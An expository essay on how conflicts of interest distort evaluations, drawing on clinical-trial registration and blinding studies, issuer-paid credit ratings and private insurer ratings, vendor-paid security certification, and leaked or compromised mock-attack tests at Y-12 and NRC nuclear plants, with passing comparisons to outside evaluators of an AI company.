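Registering a trial on time doesn't stop researchers from changing its main outcome later. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared the registry records of 147 adequately registered trials with the published articles. The main outcomes differed in 46 trials (31%). The team could tell which result the change favoured in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant one.

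Ben Goldacre and colleagues tried to correct such changes as they happened. They checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found 58 with enough discrepancies to justify a letter to the editor (*COMPare*, 2019). The journals published only 23 of the letters. Researchers may have good reason to change an outcome, for instance if a measurement proves unreliable, but they should report the change. The 2025 revision of CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting trials, explicitly asks them to.

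Pre-registration therefore makes bias easier to detect, but how much it prevents bias depends on the people who read the record. It also doesn't correct a bad plan, since a sponsor can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative and then follow that plan exactly.

### Blinding

Blinding protects a trial's measurements from bias. A surgeon who hopes a new operation works may sincerely see a half-healed wound as healed. If another doctor judges the wound without knowing which operation the patient had, hope for the new operation cannot bias the judgement in favour of either group.

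The most direct way to measure observer bias is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues found 21 trials that did this and had usable data, covering 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed, and most needed some interpretation.

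The team calculated an odds ratio for each kind of assessor by dividing the odds of treatment failure in the group receiving the new treatment by the odds in the comparison group. A lower ratio favors the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', with a confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. If the blinded assessors' ratio were 0.80, the unblinded assessors' ratio would typically be about 0.51.

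Unblinded assessors counted 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who had received the new treatment (421 compared with 649), but only 18% fewer in the comparison group. Assessors can agree on most patients and still reach noticeably different conclusions about a treatment. In the typical trial, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying only 3% of patients would have removed the difference in the estimated effect.

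*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, 2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect by 68% when outcomes were scored on a rating scale.

The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), had a very different result. It compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment, and covered 1,153 trials in all. For subjective outcomes judged by observers, the ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. The study also found no clear average effect from blinding patients or the staff who treated them.

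The results may conflict because MetaBLIND compared different trials with each other. Researchers who use blinding may also run larger or more careful trials, or study different patients, and these differences can hide a bias or create one. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors of the same patients, so such differences matter much less. Their method is better for finding out whether knowing the treatment changes an assessor's judgement.

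But their trials were unusual. Fifteen of the 21 tested surgery or another procedure, and researchers may have used two sets of assessors because they expected the outcome to be hard to judge. The effect also ranged from a ratio of 0.02 to 14.4, so in some trials the unblinded assessors were the more pessimistic. Across medicine, the average could hide large biases in some trials because many others have little or none, and some have a bias in the opposite direction. MetaBLIND did not have enough data to tell whether the bias varied in this way.

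Imperfect blinding could dilute the effect further. Assessors can sometimes guess the treatment from its side effects, and Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer from an article who had been blinded. But this can't be the whole explanation. If the true ratio for unblinded assessors were 0.64 everywhere, and assessors in half of the supposedly blinded trials could tell who had received what, the measured ratio would be about √0.64, or 0.80, which is still outside MetaBLIND's interval.

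Both findings can be true if knowing the treatment biases some judgements a lot and most only a little. A 36% exaggeration shouldn't be expected in every unblinded trial, but an average effect near zero isn't a reason to drop blinding either, and Moustgaard and colleagues recommend keeping it. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the wider evidence as inconsistent.

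The evidence that a lack of blinding distorts subjective outcomes most is surprisingly weak. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review, the ratio was 0.55 for highly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but this difference could be due to chance. MetaBLIND found no clear pattern.

### Monitoring committees and raw data

Somebody has to look at the results while a trial is still running, in case the drug is killing people or works so well that withholding it would be wrong. If the sponsor did this, it could stop the trial when the results happened to look good. A useless drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once if its results are tested at five evenly spaced points, each time at the usual 5% level.

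Large trials therefore often have an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The committee sees the results for each group while the sponsor and the trial's doctors remain blinded. It follows stopping rules that the researchers wrote in advance, which require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early on than later. It then advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

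The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list. Doctors were already prescribing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because they believed this would save lives. In 1989, the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs because more patients were dying on them than on placebo. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

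Stopping a trial early because the treatment works can leave other questions unanswered. Researchers ended PREVENT, a trial of treatment for recurrent blood clots, once the benefit on its main outcome was clear. Kaplan and Irvin note that full follow-up might also have shown whether the treatment reduced deaths.

The sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee, and can reject its advice. But the sponsor would have to explain a rejection to the regulator, and perhaps to patients' families, so the committee has more influence than its formal powers alone would give it.

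After the trial, the FDA receives the data on individual patients as well as the company's report. Its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis or try another, and its inspectors can compare the data with hospital records. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on companies' analyses, and began a pilot project on individual patients' data only in 2022.

A trial of paroxetine in teenagers shows why access to the underlying data matters. The drug's maker funded the trial, and a 2001 journal article on it presented paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury and colleagues later obtained the data and found, in *Restoring Study 329* (2015), that the drug had worked no better than placebo and had caused more harm, including suicidal behaviour. They could not have established this from the published article alone.

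### Where refusal makes the difference

The FDA gets complete files because it can refuse to approve a drug, and a company that can't sell its drug loses what it spent developing it. Companies therefore send the FDA the failed trials that they leave out of journals. Medical journals have a similar but weaker power, because they can refuse to publish a trial. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005, the year the journals' registration rule took effect. Ethics committees can also stop a trial from starting if its design would expose patients to needless risk.

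Rules have worked less well when companies can break them and still get what they need. US law requires many researchers to publish their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, with daily fines for those who don't. By the time of Turner and colleagues' 2022 article, the government could have collected more than $5 billion in these fines but had not. Oostrom cites an estimate that fewer than half of researchers complied. Even the journals' threat loses force when editors don't carry it out, and many have continued to publish trials that researchers registered late or never.

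The power to refuse a drug also doesn't guarantee that the regulator will be strict. The FDA approved the antidepressant vilazodone after two of its seven trials were positive. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that two trials out of two favour it is about 1 in 1,600. With seven trials, the chance that at least two favour it is about 1 in 80. That is still unlikely, and trials of effective antidepressants often fail because many patients on placebo also improve. But doctors who read only the journals saw the two positive trials and none of the other five. The drug's benefit was 0.28 standard deviations in the published trials and 0.16 in the FDA's files.

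For a long time the FDA did little to correct such impressions and kept its reasons for refusing drugs largely secret. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases contained 14% of the agency's statements about what was wrong. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters.

Companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, so the agency partly depends on the industry it judges. But a company that expects a refusal can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator, because there isn't one.

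## Credit ratings and security certificates: when the judged choose the judge

A company that sells bonds can choose who judges it, unlike a drug company facing the FDA. It picks a credit rating agency and pays the agency's fee, and in some markets it can drop an agency whose rating it doesn't like. Makers of security products choose and pay their testing laboratories in much the same way, and Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its outside evaluators.

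### How an agency rates a bond

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a credit rating is an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay it. Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch rate bonds from AAA, for the safest, down to D, for those in default. Moody's, the other large agency, uses similar grades. Pluses and minuses divide most grades into smaller steps called notches. Some investors, such as insurers, can hold only bonds rated BBB− or better, or must keep more capital in reserve against lower-rated bonds. A good rating therefore lets a borrower pay less interest.

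The borrower, or issuer, gives the agency its accounts and often some confidential information. An analyst studies them and proposes a rating to a committee, which votes on it. The agency tells the issuer the result before publishing it, and later upgrades or downgrades the bond if the issuer's finances change. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the sum borrowed for most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). At that rate, rating a $500 million bond would cost the issuer up to $212,500.

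Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. The economist Lawrence White, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, noted that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who hadn't paid.

For four years, then, issuers paid one of the two main agencies and investors paid the other. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this period to test whether who paid affected the ratings. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent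 to moving one bond in five up a full category. This rise reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because Moody's rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings. Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more at stake.

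But some of the higher ratings may have been accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may also give it more information, and some weaker companies may have deserved better ratings than S&P could justify from public accounts. After the switch, agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. The comparison with Moody's shows that payment changed the ratings, but it is less clear how much of the change was bias.

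Having investors pay for ratings again would create a different conflict, because investors who already own a bond also gain from a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, but less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Lucas argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (2023) that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not by itself make them accurate.

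### Shopping for a rating

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose several agencies are right on average, but each makes a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch. If the issuer sees two ratings and pays only for the higher one, the published rating will be about 0.56 notches too high on average, or about 0.85 if it chooses from three. This practice, called rating shopping, works only if the issuer can keep the unwanted ratings from being published.

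Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds in the US can't easily do that, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all the bonds that companies sell to the public there, whether or not the issuer pays. The agencies can do this because companies publish detailed accounts.

Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, were different. A CDO is a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities that a bank divides into slices called tranches. Income from the pool goes to the senior tranche first, so that tranche can be safer than most of the assets behind it. The more of the CDO an agency rates AAA, the more money the bank can raise cheaply. An agency couldn't rate the CDO without the bank's information about the pool.

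Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how banks bargained with rating agencies. Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The bank and the agency could then discuss the assumptions. If they didn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

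Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including the share of each CDO that the agency's own model supported rating AAA. In 84% of cases, the agency approved a larger AAA share than its model supported. The average difference between the two shares was 12.1 percentage points.

The agency made its largest adjustments where the model was least favourable. Among the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% on average, and the agency approved 69.4%. For a $500 million CDO, that difference would increase the AAA tranche from $213 million to $347 million. Among the fifth with the highest model results, the average adjustment was about zero.

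Analysts may know things that a model leaves out, so an adjustment alone isn't evidence of bias. But Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the manager's experience or by protections such as insurance. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, whereas adjustments based on expertise should have made the ratings more reliable. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had made no adjustments and had applied its published standards for default risk, it would have rated the average AAA tranche BBB.

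There was little sign of deliberate misconduct. According to Griffin and Tang, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had examined more than two million emails from the agencies, and the evidence against the agencies came mainly from a few embarrassing emails. Analysts who sincerely believed in each adjustment could have produced the same pattern.

The agencies also seem to have adapted to each other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single rating. If banks had merely picked the most generous of several independent opinions, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer. Agencies raised their ratings beyond what their models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. This is called catering: the agency changes its judgement to keep the customer. A second opinion therefore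 adds little protection if the second judge is competing for the same client.

### The reputation argument

Agencies have long answered that pleasing issuers this way would hurt their own business. Investors use ratings only because they trust them, and an issuer has no reason to buy a rating that investors ignore. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, called preserving the agency's track record "our bread and butter".

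The argument depends on whether an agency gains more from one generous rating than it can expect to lose in future business. Suppose an inflated rating would bring the agency $1 million now, investors have a one in five chance of noticing, and exposure would cost it $10 million in later profits. The expected loss is $2 million, so an honest rating is more profitable. If a new competitor has already reduced those later profits to $4 million, the expected loss is only $0.8 million, and inflating the rating becomes more profitable. The same can happen in a boom, which raises today's fees, or when investors are trusting and so less likely to notice.

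In a 2009 model by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro found that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. Anthropic's preference for reviewers who don't depend entirely on AI companies for revenue follows the same logic as the first model.

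Feedback on ratings is also slow. Many corporate bonds mature ten or even twenty years after an agency first rates them, and most never default. By the time investors can tell that an agency's standards have slipped, the people responsible may have collected their bonuses and left.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition weakens reputation by studying Fitch's growth. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. They compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave across these industries between 1995 and 2006.

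Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-notch rise for about one company in five, or one in nine when each company was compared only with itself over time. The ratings also became less informative. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

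Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for credit, and companies' accounts predicted default at least as well where its share was high. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found that the relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings disappeared after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The effect of competition on corporate ratings is therefore still in dispute.

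Better evidence shows that reputation doesn't fully protect ratings from the client's interests. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises after some downgrades of the borrower but not others. Under a 2005 loan agreement, a cut in Disney's rating from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further cut to A− could have added about $225,000 a year in interest. An agency that cares only about the risk of default should ignore this difference.

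Agencies were 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to be profitable for the agency. Herpfer and Maturana compared the same loan at different times, so the result doesn't depend on which companies choose such loans. The effect also appeared after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their troubles.

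The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the bias. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the interest they added for risk was higher by about 6% of its average. They were also more likely to sell such loans, often to investment funds that demanded much less compensation for the bias. Reputation is supposed to work through the people who rely on a judgement, but here the banks that understood the bias could pass the risk to buyers who didn't.

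### Analysts and their next employers

An agency's reputation may matter less to an analyst who plans to leave. Analysts often go to work for companies they have rated or for the investment banks that sell the bonds. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies, so they weren't simply optimistic.

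The prospect of a better job can also make people work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 Moody's analysts who rated 24,406 CDOs and similar securities between 2000 and 2009. More than a quarter of them later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities Moody's rated. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their colleagues were 78% more likely to do so. Rating generously overall did not help an analyst get hired, but rating a particular bank's securities generously made a job at that bank more likely.

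Kempf concludes that a ban on all such moves could make ratings worse, because analysts would have less reason to show their skill. A narrower ban on joining companies they have recently rated would remove most of the temptation to favor those companies while keeping much of the incentive to show skill. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US financial reform after the crisis, was milder still. If an analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate, the agency must review the analyst's last year of work on it and correct any rating that the conflict influenced.

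Analysts who stay at a rating agency also have reason to care about promotion. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, 2019) found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts, but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. In an earlier version of the paper, analysts who were accurate without being too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted. Companies were also more likely to get a new analyst after a downgrade.

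### Reforms after the financial crisis

Regulators first tried to separate rating decisions from sales. SEC rules adopted in 2014 forbid an agency to issue a rating if anyone who sells its services helped decide it, or if sales considerations influenced the people who decided it. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million to settle charges that its commercial staff had tried to pressure analysts over a mortgage security five years earlier. S&P had reported the matter itself, so the rule gave someone inside the agency a reason to act. But analysts still know that they work for a firm that needs clients, even if they never talk to the sales team.

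A more radical plan would have stopped issuers from choosing who gave the first rating. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board, made up mostly of investors, that would assign an agency to give the first rating of each CDO or similar product. The issuer would still have paid and could have bought further ratings, but it couldn't have avoided the assigned agency. An agency would have had no reason to please an issuer who couldn't send it more business, provided the board didn't reward leniency in some other way.

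The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. Critics had argued that guaranteed work would weaken agencies' incentive to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for an official one. SEC staff reported in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but the SEC never set up the board, so nobody knows how serious these problems would have been.

In 2011 the European Commission proposed making most issuers change rating agencies after a few years, but the regulation that took effect in 2013 requires this only for re-securitisations, which are CDO-like products built from pieces of other securitisations. Issuers must generally change agencies after four years, and small agencies are exempt. Hardly anyone was selling re-securitisations by then, so the rule provides little evidence about whether rotation improves ratings. The useful evidence on rotation comes from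 auditing. An earlier European rule also requires individual analysts to rotate, and the lead analyst on a company can serve for at most four years.

Governments also sued over the agencies' ratings before the crisis. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies became more willing to impose costly downgrades after the settlements, and the bias was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. Their test covers only one kind of loan. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, for government debt, greater regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

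### Private ratings for insurers

The problem has since moved to ratings that the public can't see. A growing share of companies borrow from investment funds and insurers rather than selling bonds publicly. An agency can rate such a loan in a private letter that only the borrower and a few investors receive. Other investors can't compare the rating with the loan's later performance, so the agency's concern for its reputation puts much less pressure on it to rate accurately.

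US life insurers buy a lot of this debt. Since 2004 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common rules, has let an approved agency's rating replace its own assessment of most bonds. The NAIC converts the rating into a grade that determines how much capital the insurer must hold, so both the issuer and the insurer benefit from a high rating. In 2024 private ratings accounted for 42% of the securities filings the NAIC reviewed, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Small and medium-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings insurers used.

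NAIC analysts compared these ratings with their own. In 2023, 109 securities moved from an NAIC assessment to a private rating, and nearly all got a better grade. The average improvement was 2.74 notches, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, with 3.01 at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Insurers had most to gain by moving the securities that the NAIC had graded harshly, so the sample was not random and the average overstates how generous private ratings are in general. It is still a reasonable measure of how much the insurers that switched gained from being able to choose.

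Everyone in the dispute that followed the comparison had a stake in it. Fitch, one of the large agencies, used the comparison in a report critical of smaller competitors. In May 2025 the NAIC removed its report from its website for "further editorial work" and said people could misconstrue or misuse it (NAIC 2025). KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, accused Fitch of using retracted data to break into the private market. Fitch told The DESK that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions.

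Economists at Columbia Business School reported in June 2026 that private ratings systematically understate risk (Bloomberg, *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says*, 2026). Insurers wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with the same NAIC grade, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often. Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion to $481 billion over the study period, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bonds, according to Institutional Investor. The rating agency KBRA disputes the findings (Insurance Business, *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*). Part of the gap in write-downs could come from the kinds of assets that get private ratings, but an accurate rating should already account for that.

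The NAIC has taken back some of the judging. Since January 2026 it has been able to challenge an agency's rating. Its staff analyse the security themselves, and a group of regulators reviews the case only if the staff's grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, as NAIC explains. A rating that is two notches too generous will therefore stand. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the NAIC also announced new checks on ratings, valuations and reinsurance in September 2026.

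### Certified payment terminals

Like bond investors, most buyers of security products can't judge the quality of what they're buying. They can't tell whether a card terminal protects their customers' PINs, for example, so they rely on a certificate. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, the vendor usually chooses and pays the licensed commercial laboratory that does the tests. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in his textbook *Security Engineering* that vendors look for the most lenient laboratory. A laboratory known for finding awkward faults would lose customers to a cheaper, quicker one.

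In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of two models of card terminal widely used in Britain. Both had passed the card industry's security evaluations. The researchers found that people with basic technical skills and little money could defeat the protections in both and obtain customers' card details and PINs.

The researchers then tried to find out how the terminals had passed. The banks' payments association described them as "evaluated" under the Common Criteria, which sounds like "certified" but means much less. When a product is certified, a national authority oversees the laboratory's work and publishes a report. The British authority had not certified these terminals, and the companies involved did not provide the evaluation reports to the researchers, so outsiders could not tell whether the laboratory had missed the weakness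 or had noticed it and considered it acceptable.

The losses from a mistake also fell on people who had no say in choosing the laboratory. Vendors wanted quick approval, and shops wanted cheap terminals. Banks set the requirements, but when a thief used the correct PIN, a bank could suspect the customer of carelessness and refuse a refund. Cardholders had the most reason to want a strict test but could not demand one. *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012), by Murdoch, Mike Bond and Anderson, traces banking's certification standards to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. A defence ministry that certifies computers for its own secrets suffers if the certificate is wrong, so it has a reason to be strict that a vendor's laboratory lacks.

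Two terminals are too few to show how often laboratories are too lenient, and an independent laboratory might have missed the same faults. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman's study of the seals that websites buy to reassure visitors, used a larger sample. It compared sites carrying a seal from the company TRUSTe with other sites, using an independent service's ratings of which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. The TRUSTe sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy than the others.

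Payment is only part of the explanation. Dishonest sites have the most to gain from a seal, so they are more eager to apply, but they could get one only if the checks were weak. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review of certified sites more than 1,000 times, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Sites also paid for BBBOnLine, a competing seal, but its requirements were stricter, and Edelman did not find the same problem with it.

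## Testers employed by the organisation they test: nuclear plant guards and Boeing's safety staff

At some American nuclear sites, the company that supplied the guards also helped to run the mock attacks that tested them. At Boeing, company employees certify aircraft on the government's behalf. These arrangements resemble an AI lab's more closely than bond ratings or vendor-paid laboratory tests do, because the testers work for the organisation they test rather than for a separate firm.

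### A mock attack that went too well

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. A contractor, Wackenhut Services, took over guarding it in January 2000. The site staged mock attacks, using laser equipment instead of live fire, to check whether the guards could stop terrorists. Each mock attack cost $50,000 to $85,000, so staff simulated most scenarios on a computer and staged only a few.

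On June 26, 2003, the guards faced four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's manager suspected a leak and asked the inspector general of the Department of Energy (DOE) for help. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the participating guards had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others to do. The inspector general considered the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

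The manager became suspicious only because the result could be compared with a prediction. Suppose guards whom the computer expects to lose decisively still win one time in ten. They would win both of two such fights in one test out of a hundred. If advance knowledge raises the chance of winning both to one in two, a manager who had put the chance of a leak at 5% should now put it at about 72%. The figure would be lower if the simulation generally underrated the guards, since it would then tend to be wrong about both fights together. Without a prediction, four wins would have looked like good news, and the manager might never have asked for an investigation.

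The inspector general's staff interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had been giving guards secret details of tests since the mid-1980s, under several contractors, including which building the mock attackers would choose and whether they would stage a diversion. Some guards also described colleagues disabling the laser gear that recorded hits, and managers replacing scheduled guards with better-prepared ones.

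The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to support or refute them. Two Wackenhut employees accused of taking part denied it. They said the company concentrated its training on the most vulnerable places, which were also the most likely targets in a test, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. That could explain some of the accounts, but not the claim that managers told guards the exact number of attackers about three weeks before an exercise in late 2000 or early 2001.

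Wackenhut employees helped plan the tests that Wackenhut guards took, and the government's evaluation of the company's work helped determine its fee. The inspector general asked officials to reconsider whether one contractor should both provide the guards and help plan their tests, and to take the findings into account when they set the fee. The agency in charge of Y-12 agreed and listed corrective measures. Wackenhut had already changed one practice. Guards who would normally have been relieving colleagues had sometimes waited, armed, to join an exercise, which could add six or seven defenders. Under the new procedure, staff recorded where everyone was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions.

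The problem persisted. After later reports of leaked test answers at Y-12, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, pointed out that cheating had happened there before.

### Wackenhut as guard and mock attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees commercial nuclear power plants and has used mock attacks in its security evaluations since 1982. Before September 2001, the attackers were police officers or guards, some of them from the plant being tested. Pilot exercises after the September 11 attacks showed that these mock attackers didn't always fight as well as trained terrorists would.

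In December 2003 the NRC's commissioners decided to set standards for a permanent force of mock attackers and let the nuclear industry supply it. The NRC would have had to hire 40 people to build its own force, and its staff didn't expect to manage that by the October 2004 deadline. The industry had been reluctant to create a single force because it feared the attackers would become more capable than the threat that plants had to defend against.

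In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, gave the contract to The Wackenhut Corporation, the parent company of Y-12's guard contractor. Wackenhut also guarded about half the country's nuclear power plants. POGO called this "a blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman.

The institute chose Wackenhut from two bidders because the company already had the staff, administration and experience to start on time. The choice surprised the head of the NRC office responsible for the exercises, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). Some of that office's staff had deliberately avoided learning about the bids so as not to influence them. The official who drafted the plan had instead imagined guards from across the industry joining the force for two or three years and then returning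 to train their colleagues.

The inspector general also found that when NRC staff gave the commissioners their options, they left out a written offer from the Department of Energy. The department would probably have supplied attackers from Wackenhut Services, which guarded no commercial plants but was the contractor at Y-12. Many of the few people who know how to attack a nuclear plant work for companies that guard one.

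After protests from Congress and the public, the industry made three commitments. The manager of the mock attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its nuclear guard business. The mock attack force would recruit from all plants, including those guarded by competitors, and about a third of its members came from other firms. No member would take part in a mock attack on their home plant.

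The institute could check the last two commitments against staff lists, but had to rely on the chief executive's assurance for the first. An NRC official did look at Wackenhut's organisation chart and meet the chief executive. But the commitments were voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them. The new reporting line also did not remove the conflict, because the chief executive was responsible for both businesses.

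The NRC's own role in the exercises offered stronger protection. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the plan of attack and decided the result. Its contractors followed the attackers, while inspectors watched the guards and knew how long each should take to reach a given post. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. They concluded that the inspectors' methods appeared good enough to detect irregularities, but that nobody could guarantee that the two sides of Wackenhut weren't exchanging information. One commissioner thought the conflict had been worse under the old system, in which a plant's guards might play the attackers at their own workplace.

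An NRC director had worried that Wackenhut might test its competitors' plants more aggressively than its own. The NRC could look for this by comparing results at the two groups of plants, but it would need a lot of data. If each group had 32 plants and each plant had a 15% chance of failing a round of tests, Wackenhut's plants would have at least three fewer failures than the others in about one round in five by chance alone. Outsiders can't make the comparison because the NRC keeps the results secret to avoid helping real attackers.

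### Advance notice and the choice of threat

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, watched three of the new inspections at two plants. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes lapses in secrecy at two of the three inspections. During a safety check before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that might have shown guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Many people also knew the plans, though they had signed nondisclosure forms.

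The NRC told plants the date of an inspection 8 to 12 weeks ahead. Some notice is unavoidable, because a plant needs other guards on duty during the exercise and must keep the two groups from shooting at each other. But the exercises also followed a predictable timetable, and the mock attack usually began soon after the agreed period opened. A plant that knows the date can rest its best guards and repair its cameras, so the exercise measures how well it defends itself when prepared, which may be better than on an ordinary night.

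The NRC had also given two of its contractors a list of the plants it would test over the next three years, which they didn't need. The NRC's inspector general obtained information that an employee on loan to the Nuclear Energy Institute might have passed on the date of a test at one of their own company's plants. In March 2006, the Wackenhut manager whose job was to keep the attackers separate from the guards moved to an operations post elsewhere in the company, and presumably took what he knew with him.

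The plants also supplied the controllers, who follow each participant and act as referees. One plant used volunteers with no security background. The NRC concluded that their poor training and problems with the laser equipment were among the reasons it couldn't reach a definite verdict there.

That inspection is also the best evidence that the system could produce an unwelcome result despite Wackenhut's role. Some or all of the attackers got inside the plant's protected area in all three scenarios, and the NRC refused to confirm that the defences worked. It required the plant to install new equipment immediately, and its inspectors stayed until this was done. The owner said it spent another $37 million on security in the next six months, and the plant passed a second test. However, the GAO doesn't identify the plant or its guard company.

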